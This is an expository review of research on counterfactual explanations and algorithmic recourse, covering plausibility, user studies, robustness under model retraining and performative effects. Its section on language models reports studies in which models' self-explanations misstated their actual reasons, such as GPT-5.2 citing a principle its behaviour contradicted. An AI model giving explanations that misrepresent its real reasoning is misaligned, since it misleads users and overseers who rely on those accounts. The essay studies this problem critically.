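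With some features protected, valid counterfactuals were 18% closer to the original input on average. The results ranged from 66% closer on one credit dataset to 35% further away on handwritten digits, with a second credit dataset at 18% further away. Searches also failed more often. With no features protected, average validity fell from 94% to 91%, and on census incomes it fell from 99% to 68%. The researchers argue that the lower validity is not a defect, because the training removes easy, unrealistic ways to change the output and longer searches can find more of the remaining ones.

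The special training most clearly improved resistance to attack. Strong adversarial changes reduced the accuracy of some conventional networks almost to zero, while the specially trained networks stayed much more accurate. The training substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered data for only one dataset.

The training in these experiments worked best when ECCCo supplied the counterfactuals, which supports the critics of plausibility. With REVISE, plausibility usually improved less and was more likely to get worse. The researchers had expected this, because counterfactuals that get their realism from a separate model contain little information about what the classifier needs to unlearn.

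Protecting age had mixed effects. In data on credit card defaults, the network's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero. Reducing this sensitivity is better than giving an actionable counterfactual that leaves out age while the model still uses it. But in another credit dataset, the same measure rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The paper also warns that other features can act as proxies for a protected one, and that a lender could misuse the method to shift its model towards features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change.

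Counterfactual training reduces the disagreement but doesn't settle it. When fewer meaningless changes to an input alter a model's output, plausible counterfactuals leave out less of the model's behavior. But someone first has to check whether such changes remain, and a method designed to avoid them is poorly suited to finding them.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can both make a decision and write the counterfactual that explains it. It doesn't need a separate generative model, because it writes realistic text by default. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the model and the task. It tested whether counterfactuals changed the model's own prediction, but this test does not show whether a much smaller change would have been enough.

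Mayne and colleagues could check both in their 2025 study because they knew each model's prediction for every possible input. Their three datasets each had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 inputs. When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, models found the closest one in 3% of cases on average. This rose to 15% when they asked for the smallest sufficient change, with no model exceeding 32% on any dataset.

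When prompted only for what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such answers are valid but reveal almost nothing about where the boundary lies. When prompted for the smallest change, o3 gave valid answers only about 40% of the time, though these overshot the closest counterfactual by only 1% to 2% of the data's range.

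Randomness does not explain most of these failures, although *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, objects to tests of this kind because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 always identified the nearest of four candidates when asked.

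The models did not seem to use their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found no explicit attempt to predict its own response. The traces often referred to the boundary of some external model. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

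Kalyvas and colleagues found that prompts can also make explanations look better without making them more accurate. In one of three prompting styles, they had a model name the words behind its prediction and then change only those words. This style's edits best matched the evidence marked by human annotators in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. But keeping the original prediction in the conversation changed the model's prediction most often in 12 of the 20. With the largest Qwen model on film reviews, naming the words first improved the match with human evidence but cut the share of successful edits from 94% to 83%, though one smaller model did better on both measures. An edit can target the words a person would choose and still misrepresent a model that relied on other words.

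*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions, using 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Reading the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the errors made by the observers, which were other language models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

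These pairs came from real data or realistic scenarios, and the researchers chose them partly to avoid incoherent changes. Their result therefore supports self-explanations as a guide to how models treat ordinary cases, but it gives little evidence about whether an odd change would alter the answer.

Odd changes to an input can be informative. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The renaming is meaningless for the task, because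 it doesn't change what the program does, but it shows anyone who can read code that the model was relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

This weakens the reply that a meaningless change explains nothing. Scattered pixel changes are irrelevant to the task, and people can't understand them. Renamed inputs and a household of zero people are just as irrelevant, but people understand them immediately, and a plausibility test could reject either one.

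Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. Mayne and colleagues thought this sort of training was missing. But the task was easier than finding a closest counterfactual. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15. Edits in between, which are the ones nearest the boundary, were left out. For now, the safest course is to treat a model's counterfactual as a guess and run the altered input in a new conversation, then try smaller changes to see whether they would have been enough.

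## Which kind helps people

Anyone with access to a model can check how it responds to an altered input, but finding out whether a counterfactual helps people requires a user study. Such studies are rare. Keane and colleagues found that only 7% of the papers they surveyed compared methods by testing them on users.

"Help" can also mean several things. Suppose the loan applicant hears that a balance of $30,000 would have got them the loan. They may learn enough about the model to predict whether the bank would lend to a friend, they may be satisfied with the explanation, or they may be able to act on it and get the loan. Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, although Kölmel, Becker and colleagues treat learning and satisfaction as separate outcomes in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

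People can trust an explanation without learning from it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals did not improve participants' ability to predict the right treatment, yet participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

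### The Alien Zoo

The most direct test of closest against plausible counterfactuals is a game in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). Players imagined that they ran a zoo for aliens and had to work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack of aliens grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. After every second round, players saw their last two diets and, for each, a diet that would have worked better. This better diet was always the closest counterfactual for some players and always a plausible one for the others.

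Growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. The researchers trained a decision tree on examples of this rule, and the tree determined how fast each pack grew. A counterfactual was plausible if the same diet appeared in the tree's training data.

Suppose a player chooses five leaves of plant 2, three of plant 4 and three of plant 5. The aliens do badly because neither condition holds. If the tree has learned the rule, either one fewer leaf of plant 4 or one more leaf of plant 5 would be enough. If neither of those diets is in the training data, the plausible counterfactual has to be more distant, and it may also change plants 1 and 3 unnecessarily.

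Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible group to do better, because typical cases should give people a more accurate picture of the data. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded 26 for rushing, inattention or repetitive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest group did better. The two groups' packs developed differently over the game (p = .017, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the kind of counterfactual made no difference). The gap appeared late, with the closest group's packs larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over all 12 rounds, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .112). Both groups sped up by about the same amount.

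After the game, players said which plants had mattered and rated the feedback. None of the differences in this table is significant.

| Measure (average) | Closest group | Plausible group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about which plants mattered (out of 5, with 2.5 expected from guessing) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers about which plants did not matter (same scale) | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Rating: the feedback helped me increase the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 |
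| Rating: I could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| Rating: the feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 |

Only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing at naming the plants that mattered. This is weak evidence for plausibility because the two groups' scores were not significantly different from each other.

The main result also calls for caution. The paper seems to have swapped the test statistics for rounds 11 and 12, since each one fits the p value and effect size given for the other round. Once they are swapped back, the p value of .012 for round 11 turns out not to be corrected for the researchers having compared the groups in 12 separate rounds. With that correction, only the difference in round 12 would be significant.

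Pack size also compounds from round to round, so a large gap at the end may come from a small lead earlier on. Each round multiplied the pack by a number between 0 and 2, which means a player who found the best diet two rounds before another could finish with four times as many aliens. Kuhl and colleagues describe the overall effect as relatively small and say it needs confirmation in larger studies.

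### Why small changes might teach more

Kuhl and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing plausibility in the data from psychological plausibility. Psychologists define psychological plausibility in several ways. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a hypothetical event plausible if it was easy to imagine. In later experiments, people judged a counterfactual more plausible the more similar it seemed to what had happened. Other researchers connect plausibility with probability, or with how well an event fits what a person knows.

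The players knew nothing about alien diets, so they had no reason to find a diet from the training data more likely than any other. They could only see how much it differed from the one they had chosen. Kuhl and colleagues therefore suggest that the closest counterfactuals may have felt more plausible to players than the "plausible" ones.

This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not ask players how plausible they found the diets. They also suggest that a small difference may motivate players by making them feel they only just missed a better result, and that a large difference may be harder to take in.

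A simpler possibility is that small changes make it easier to see which plants matter. A player who learns that one leaf less of plant 4 would have worked can infer that plant 4 is important, but a player whose counterfactual changes four plants can't tell which change made the difference. If this explained the result, the closest group should have been better at naming the relevant plants, and it wasn't. Players could also have improved their results by copying the recommended diets without understanding them, so pack size may partly measure how well people followed advice.

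The design also gave plausible counterfactuals little chance to help. The researchers started with a dataset that contained every diet equally often, then took a sample of 10,922 cases so that the closest and plausible counterfactuals would differ. The sample could include at most about a third of the diets, and those left out were no stranger than those included. But in the loan example, few customers with a salary of $75,000 have a balance of $30,000, from which the applicant can learn something about how people's finances usually look. Plausible counterfactuals in the game still had the main disadvantage of requiring larger changes, but they lacked much of their main advantage, which is showing what real cases usually look like.

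The result is still good evidence against assuming that people always learn more from real cases, but it applies to novices learning an invented system, under one definition of plausibility. It also provides little evidence about recourse, since players could change any plant freely and without affecting the others. The game does seem suitable for studying explanations, since Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) found in a companion study, *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, that counterfactuals improved both performance and ratings compared with no explanation.

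More recent work suggests that realistic cases and small changes can be combined. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from property valuation, in which an appraiser takes the known price of a similar house and adjusts it for each difference. The system starts from a real house and changes it into the one the user is interested in, ideally altering each attribute only once, and shows how the model's estimate changes at each step. Users judged more accurately with these steps than with real houses alone or with adjustments that assumed straight-line trends. The experiment didn't compare closest with plausible counterfactuals, but it supports the idea that a realistic example is more informative when people can see what each difference contributes.

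### The counterfactuals people draw

If people find small changes more plausible, they might also make small changes when they create counterfactuals themselves. Delaney and colleagues tested this with images. They trained a neural network to classify handwritten digits and selected 50 that it had misclassified. For each one, 42 computer science students were given the network's label and the correct digit, for example a 5 that had been labeled as a 3. The students then edited the image on a screen to help the network label it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest changes needed.

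The researchers gave the same images to four automated methods, including REVISE, which uses a generative model, and one similar to Wachter and colleagues' method. The students' edits were significantly larger than those of every method except REVISE. Students asked for the smallest changes edited less, but still more than the other three methods. The students' images were also much clearer examples of the correct digit. They scored 0.94 on a measure of the network's confidence, while no method scored above 0.66.

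A pilot with five students and 30 quick sketches of objects gave similar results. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the automated methods that found a counterfactual changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. People's versions were also closer to typical examples of the correct class in the network's internal representation. But on an outlier test of plausibility, where higher is better, REVISE scored 0.32 for the digits and the students scored 0.06.

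Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples over minimal edits. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the students never saw or judged the automated counterfactuals and didn't know where the network's decision boundary was. Someone who wants a program to recognise a 5, but doesn't know how small a change would be enough, has good reason to draw an unmistakable 5. The researchers also averaged the students' edits to each image before comparing them with the automated ones, and the averages may have looked more typical than any single drawing.

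The study casts doubt on the idea that psychological plausibility is mainly a matter of similarity. Delaney and colleagues note that psychologists more often describe plausibility as consistency with what a person already knows. That could reconcile the two experiments, because participants already knew what a 5 looks like but had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, so this is speculation.

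The loan applicant is in between. They know their own finances well but have never seen the bank's data. A balance of $30,000 is unusual for their salary, but someone who already has $25,000 would find it believable.

### What people say they prefer

In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) asked people which explanations from three methods they found more satisfying. DiCE searches for counterfactuals that involve small changes but also differ from one another. FACE returns only real cases. The researchers' own method is a compromise, with a setting that controls how far a counterfactual can move from the original case towards the rest of the data.

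Each participant saw 12 pairs of explanations for one kind of decision, chose the more satisfying explanation in each pair and gave a reason. The researchers expected people to like FACE best and DiCE least. The table gives the clearest preference for each kind of decision.

| Decision | Choices | Clearest preference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 430 | the compromise over FACE | .062 |
| Lung cancer (artificial data) | 481 | DiCE over FACE | .014 |
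| Income above $50,000 | 573 | FACE over DiCE | .084 |

Williams and colleagues found no universal preference, but reported that people liked more distant counterfactuals, which seemed to offer a more detailed plan and more ways to act. This conclusion rests mainly on the reasons people wrote for their choices. For credit risk, people gave more detail as a reason for 28 choices and fewer changes as a reason for only 2. For income, the figures were at least 40 and 8.

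That is weak evidence that people prefer more distant counterfactuals. Comments in favour of more detail accompanied only about 7% of the choices for credit risk and income, and they mostly concerned the number of changes. A counterfactual can change many features slightly and still be close. The only significant preference was for DiCE, the method that makes the smallest changes, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the nine comparisons. The test also treated every choice as independent, although each person made several.

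The comments are more useful as evidence of what people mean by "satisfying". Some participants chose the explanation that mentioned the features they thought a lender should consider. One objected to working 99 hours a week, and another would rather have yellow fingers than anxiety. Some rejected an explanation because they didn't believe such a small change would raise the person's income above $50,000. These participants may dislike an accurate explanation because they disagree with the model, and their dissatisfaction would then be weak evidence of how well the explanation describes it.

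People can favour plausible counterfactuals more clearly when they rate realism. Delaney and colleagues cite a user study by Förster and colleagues in which participants rated explanations from a new search method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from a method like Wachter and colleagues'. These ratings are better evidence of psychological plausibility than a statistical test, but they don't show that people learned more from the realistic explanations.

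The same review mixes up the outcomes when it says that Kuhl and colleagues found no evidence that people could distinguish between the kinds of counterfactual they compared. That fits people's ratings in the Alien Zoo, but not the difference in how well they fed the aliens.

### Actionable explanations and the ability to act

People seem to prefer explanations that mention something they can change. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues tested this in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, using an online questionnaire about heartburn, car accidents and loans. Each question offered two counterfactuals. One changed a direct cause of the outcome, and the other changed a less direct cause that the researchers considered easier to act on. For example, participants chose between "You wouldn't have heartburn if you had less stomach acid" and a version that mentioned eating a banana instead.

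Participants also ranked the causes by how easy they would be to change, and the researchers used these rankings to decide which option was more actionable for each person. The 49 valid questionnaires contained 637 answers, of which 402 favoured the more actionable option. The preference was strongest for heartburn, at 70%, and weakest for loans, at 57%, where it was not quite significant (p = .06).

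Participants agreed with the researchers about which option was more actionable in only 396 of 637 answers. This supports the finding by Choudhury and colleagues that developers are poor judges of what people find easy to change. However, the questionnaire measured perceived usefulness, and its alternatives were direct causes, so it doesn't show whether people prefer actionable counterfactuals to the closest or most plausible ones.

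Choudhury and colleagues' interviews come closer to such a comparison because they contrast personal preferences with ordinary distance, but those participants were also choosing between imaginary options.

In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) designed a seven-item questionnaire to measure perceived actionability. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. This differs from whether a counterfactual stays within a person's action set. The items cover whether the information is clear, gives the reasons for the decision, is personally relevant, is socially appropriate, helps to correct misunderstandings, suggests a feasible action and lets the person break an action down into steps.

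They tested the questionnaire with three kinds of explanation, for loan decisions and predictions that an employee would resign. A prototype described a typical case from the data. A counterfactual gave the closest case with the other outcome, using L1 distance weighted by MAD. A "directive" explanation listed steps for reaching that counterfactual. In the loan example, the counterfactual would be a target balance, such as $30,000, and the directive might be to put aside $420 a month for a year.

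The researchers divided 165 people between two studies. In the first, participants saw pairs of explanations and chose the more actionable one, without being told what "actionable" meant. They chose directives most often, then counterfactuals, then prototypes, and these differences were all significant for both kinds of decision. In the second, a different group rated the explanations using the questionnaire. Directives were again rated higher than counterfactuals for helping people identify steps, but the two did not differ significantly on whether the information suggested a feasible action. One participant thought that most people would know how to improve a credit score without being told.

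People considered closest counterfactuals more actionable than typical cases from the data, even though the search for them had no rules about what a person could change. However, the comparison put the typical cases at a disadvantage, because everyone saw the same ones regardless of the loan applicant's or employee's details. A realistic case chosen to resemble the applicant or employee might have done better.

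Perceived actionability also depends on who is reading. For the resignation predictions, participants imagined they were the employee's supervisor, and the three kinds of explanation no longer differed significantly in personal relevance or social appropriateness. Singh and colleagues suggest the questionnaire may need adapting for each use.

They also stress that it measures only whether people think they could act. An explanation can score well and still be useless. A plan to save $420 a month may be clear and divided into steps, but the applicant can't carry it out if rent and childcare take all of their spare money. A stranger rating the plan for an imaginary applicant can't know about those expenses.

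Upadhyay and colleagues got closer to measuring participants' ability to act, because they scored course plans instead of asking for opinions, although nobody had to take the courses. Newer studies have not necessarily filled the gap, since many vary something other than the kind of counterfactual. For example, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) uses another game-like platform to study what happens when users give feedback on the explanations.

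## Whether the change still works when someone acts on it

The user studies end before a real applicant would have to act. Suppose the loan applicant spends a year trying to save the missing $5,000. When they reapply, the bank may still reject them because they saved slightly less than planned, took a small pay cut, or are being assessed by a new model. Even if the bank approves the loan, the applicant may be no better able to repay it than they were a year earlier.

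### No room for error

A closest counterfactual stops at the decision boundary because going further would add distance. With a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000, the applicant scores exactly 225 (in thousands of dollars, as before). If they have saved only $29,900, the score is 224.5 and the bank refuses again. A pay cut of $10 a week would also lead to a refusal.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that all advice requiring the least effort has this weakness under two mild conditions: larger changes take more effort, and anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller version of it. Suppose the least-effort action would still work if the applicant's circumstances were slightly worse in any respect. Then the applicant could have done slightly less and still got the loan, so the action didn't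 require the least effort. The proof also covers causal advice, provided the unobserved factors are added to the rest of each equation.

Across five datasets, an adversarial attack found the smallest change in a person's features that would make the advice fail. The changes ranged from about a hundredth to a millionth of a standard deviation. In the census data, where the standard deviation of age is 13.6 years, that would be a change in age of seven weeks to seven minutes. These are worst cases, since the attack is designed to find the most damaging change. A small random change near a straight boundary helps about as often as it hurts, so the applicant's chance of a second refusal would be closer to one half.

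For a linear model, the remedy is to aim for a higher threshold than the real one. If the applicant's salary and balance may drift by a combined straight-line distance of up to $1,000, the worst drift lowers the score by √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. Aiming for a score of 230.1 keeps the advice valid under that drift and raises the recommended balance from $30,000 to about $31,020.

Not everyone can reach a higher threshold. An applicant who can raise their salary by at most 20% and their savings by at most $2,000 can score no higher than 225, so they have recourse but no margin for error. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose shifting part of the burden to the lender, who would train the model to rely less on features people can't change and to behave more like a linear model around each case. This generally gave more people robust recourse. Accuracy didn't fall on three of the five datasets, and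 it fell by up to 3% on the other two.

### The margin needed when the model changes

Banks retrain their models, and the new weights will differ a little from the old ones. Suppose each weight in the loan example may move by up to 0.1 in either direction while the threshold stays at 225. In the worst case both weights fall, and the score drops by 0.1 × (salary + balance). To be safe, the applicant therefore needs

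salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225 + 0.1 × (salary + balance).

With a salary of 75, this gives a balance of 157.5 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 32.1. The applicant has to save about $7,140 instead of $5,000, which is 43% more. If the model doesn't change, they can fall $2,140 short and still get the loan, but the margin can't cover both a shortfall and the worst change in the model.

The same calculation works for the other kinds of advice. The plausible counterfactual below uses the two-standard-deviation limit, and the size of the causal advice includes only the pay rise. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

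| Advice | Target with no margin | Size of change | Target that survives the shift | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | balance 30 | 5 | balance 32.1 | 7.1 |
| Plausible | salary 80, balance 29 | 9 | salary 84.6, balance 30.4 | 15.0 |
| Actionable (only salary can change) | salary 100 | 25 | salary 113.9 | 38.9 |
| Causal (savings follow salary) | salary 85 | 10 | salary 89.8 | 14.8 |

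Every target in the second column scores exactly 225, so they all fail if the weights drop at all. This includes the plausible profile, even though it is more realistic than the closest one.

### What happened after retraining

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) found that retraining a model on new data can invalidate earlier advice, and that advice requiring smaller changes tends to be more vulnerable. In response, *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced a method called ROAR. It finds the change in the model's weights, within a set limit, that would most undermine the current advice. It then adjusts the advice to withstand that change, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing.

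They trained a model on each of three datasets, generated advice from it, and tested whether that advice still worked on a second model trained on different data. For German credit, the second model was trained on a corrected version of the same records; for small-business loans in California, on loans from another period; and for student grades, on pupils at another Portuguese school. The table gives the share of advice that still worked for logistic regression, with the average L1 distance in brackets.

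| Method | Corrected records | Another period | Another school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 54% (1.0) | 31% (3.6) | 29% (8.4) |
| Ustun and colleagues | 53% (0.9) | 16% (1.5) | 43% (5.3) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.1) | 98% (3.1) | 67% (10.9) |

Advice can fail even if it is limited to actions that people can take. Ustun and colleagues' method finds the easiest such action, so it also stops at the decision boundary.

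ROAR usually required much larger changes. On the business loans, however, it required smaller changes than Wachter and colleagues' method, whose search had evidently gone further than necessary in a direction that didn't help. The student data are a harsh test, since a bank that retrains its model on its own customers' data will rarely see a shift as large as a move to another school.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested a causal method on the German data, where 93% of its advice still worked. They suggest this may be because the method takes account of the causal graph. But its average distance was 4.7, compared with 3.1 for ROAR, and the extra distance could explain the result just as well. ROAR did slightly better without a graph.

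### Equally accurate models, and whether plausibility helps

A bank could also have chosen a different model from the start. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, used two credit datasets to test whether advice based on one model still works for another with a similar error rate, within about five percentage points. Some of the alternative models were the same type as the original, and others were a random forest in place of a linear model or the reverse.

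They compared two methods that look for small changes, including Ustun and colleagues' method, with one that searches through an autoencoder for realistic profiles. The realistic profiles carried over better to a second model for almost every pair of models, except on home-equity data when the advice came from a random forest and the second model was linear. They also required larger changes on both datasets. Similarly, NICE's unchanged real neighbours carried over to a second model more often than its closest counterfactuals did.

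One of their examples suggests why. A 36-year-old borrower had three payments that were 30 to 59 days late and four that were more than 90 days late. Ustun and colleagues' method recommended removing one of the three and adding two payments that were 60 to 89 days late. The autoencoder's profile had no late payments and a slightly higher income. Most reasonable credit models would accept that profile, because it is far from any they would reject. But it is useless as advice, because the borrower can't erase seven late payments.

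The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because the realistic profiles are also likely to be further past the boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat realism and distance past the boundary as separate properties, and the loan example shows that a plausible profile can have no margin. Similarly, Upadhyay and colleagues prove for linear models and normally distributed data that, even when a recommended profile comes from the same distribution as the real data, its chance of failing after certain shifts in the weights has a lower bound above zero.

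When a linear model changes slightly, then, a counterfactual's margin keeps it valid, and plausibility adds nothing. Flexible models are probably different. Two accurate models have to agree on most cases where data are plentiful, but they can disagree where data are sparse, so a high score from one is weak evidence of a high score from the other. A margin measured by one model's confidence may be useless there. Comparing dense and sparse targets with the same margin would show how much density contributes, but Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment didn't do that. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), for example, treats it as a trade-off between several goals.

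### Acceptance without improvement

So far, advice has counted as working if the model accepts the person. But the bank's model only predicts who will repay, and an applicant can change that prediction without becoming any likelier to repay. For example, they could borrow $5,000 from a relative, show the bank a balance of $30,000 and return the money a week later.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", a change in the model's decision, from "improvement", a change in the actual outcome the model predicts. In its example, a hospital admits visitors if a model considers them unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops hide a symptom and may get an infected visitor admitted, whereas a vaccination lowers the risk of infection. A closest counterfactual may well recommend the cough drops. Causal recourse may do so too, because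 it models how the features affect one another but not how they relate to the infection.

Their method puts the real outcome Y into the causal model and solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x₀) over all actions a for which P(Y = 1 after a, given x₀) ≥ γ.

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan, and γ is the required probability of that outcome. Only acting on a cause of the outcome can raise its probability, so the method never recommends changing something that is only a symptom of the outcome.

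The person still needs the model to accept them. If the model's probabilities remain accurate after people act, and it accepts anyone whose score is above t, then

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) ÷ (1 − t).

If the average score after the action (γ) is 0.95 and the acceptance threshold (t) is 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. Rejected people score at most 0.5 and accepted people at most 1, so the average can only reach 0.95 if at least nine in ten are accepted.

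König and colleagues tested the method on four artificial or partly artificial populations whose causal equations they had written. In three of them, people could change the prediction with little effort and without improving, and closest and causal advice almost never led to improvement. Programmers applying for a job, for instance, were always told to polish their GitHub profiles, while the improvement-focused method told them to get a degree or more experience. In the fourth, every feature was a cause of the outcome. Causal advice led to improvement there, but only about half the time, because it took people just to the point where their predicted chance of success was 50%.

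Improvement-focused advice also worked almost as well after the researchers refitted the model on the same data, whereas the other advice often failed. The margin is probably part of the reason here too, since the method aimed for probabilities between 0.75 and 0.95. However, the advice took more effort to follow, and the method needs a correct causal graph that includes the outcome, which few lenders have.

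None of the four main kinds of counterfactual is designed to produce improvement. A plausible profile resembles those of people who repay, but someone can reach it with borrowed money. An action set can exclude borrowing, but only if the person who builds it thinks to do so. Causal advice comes closest, and König and colleagues note that restricting it to causes of the outcome would steer it towards improvement.

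However, it isn't always right to demand that applicants improve. Some refused applicants would have repaid all along and need the bank to recognise this. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable, and that people who want to contest a decision need other explanations.

### When many people follow the advice

Advice that helps one person may have a different effect when a whole population follows it. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove that offering recourse makes the best possible classifier less accurate. They assume that the classifier's decision boundary lies where the two outcomes are equally likely, and that the advice takes people only as far as that boundary.

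Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying. About ten of those refusals are mistakes. If all 100 applicants follow the advice and move to the boundary, the bank lends to them, and each now has a 50% chance of repaying. About 50 default, so the bank makes about 50 mistakes instead of ten. Mistakes increase because the advice moves people from places where the model was usually right to the boundary, where it is least certain.

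That is the favourable case, where changing the features really changes the chance of repaying. If it doesn't, about 90 of the 100 default.

In one artificial population, half the people are refused at first, and everyone refused follows the advice. The error rate then rises from about 12% to 31% in the favourable case and to 50% in the unfavourable one. The researchers also tested three counterfactual methods on real data, using a second classifier to estimate people's outcomes after they changed. With Wachter and colleagues' method on census incomes, the error rate rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression and from 16% to between 27% and 38% for neural networks, but fell from 15% to 5% for one type of tree ensemble. It rose for most other combinations of method and model on the census and home-equity data. Results for a third dataset were too noisy to interpret.

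Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial. The proof is sound, but in the favourable case I would dispute the word "harmful".

The number of applicants who would repay has risen from about 10 to 50. The error rate doesn't reflect this increase because refusing a likely defaulter counts as a success. If the bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, it breaks even on this group, as it did when it refused them all. Fifty people now have loans they can repay, but another 50 have a default on their record.

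A safer target would help. If the advice took people to a point where 90% of them repay, the bank would make about ten mistakes per 100, as it did before. Requiring plausibility doesn't reliably lead to such a target. Fokkema and colleagues point out that methods that look for dense regions don't account for the probability of a good outcome, so they avoid the extra mistakes only by chance.

The bank can also respond by raising its threshold. Suppose it knows that everyone who scores up to ten points below the threshold will follow its advice. If it raises the threshold from 225 to 235, applicants who score between 225 and 235 have to save up to $2,000 more to qualify, and the same people get loans as before the bank offered advice. If saving makes them more likely to repay, the bank has fewer defaults; otherwise, the advice creates extra work for the applicants and the bank without any benefit.

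### Advice that changes the next model

When people follow advice, their new records become training data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, a 2025 paper by König, Fokkema and three others, examines how this affects the advice. If a model favours programmers with busy GitHub profiles, and rejected applicants use software to generate activity, the next model will no longer treat activity as a sign of skill. Applicants who followed the advice may then be rejected again because so many others followed it too.

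A margin for small shifts offers little protection here, because the change affects the same feature that the advice recommends changing. In the loan example, if enough people borrow money to inflate their balances, the weight on the balance might fall from 5 to 4. An applicant with a $75,000 salary would then need a balance of $37,500, so the $32,140 that was safe against small shifts would be $5,360 short.

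The researchers simulated this in five artificial settings and one based on real college admissions data. They refitted each model on data in which a third came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for those people fell by nearly 80% with both closest and causal advice. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings. The researchers deliberately made it easier to change a feature that doesn't cause the outcome, so the figures show how bad the problem can get but don't measure how common it is.

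Acting on real causes doesn't always work either. In one constructed example, 55% of programmers with a degree are qualified. The rejected applicants have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and only 18% of them would become qualified by getting a degree. If they all get degrees and make up 20% of the new training data, the qualified share of degree holders falls to 43%. A model with a 50% threshold then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

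An improvement-focused method that used only average effects might recommend a degree to someone with an 18% chance of success, because the average chance is 55%, while one that used the full equations wouldn't. The paper proves that advice to act only on causes stays valid in some simpler settings, such as when the equations are linear and the unobserved factors are additive.

### Honouring advice already given

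A lender could avoid much of this trouble by honoring the explanations it gives. If the bank promises an applicant a loan once their balance reaches $30,000, it doesn't matter to the applicant whether the bank has retrained its model or might have chosen another. This is a good answer to model change because the bank decides when to retrain, so it is fairer for the bank to bear that risk than an applicant who has spent a year saving.

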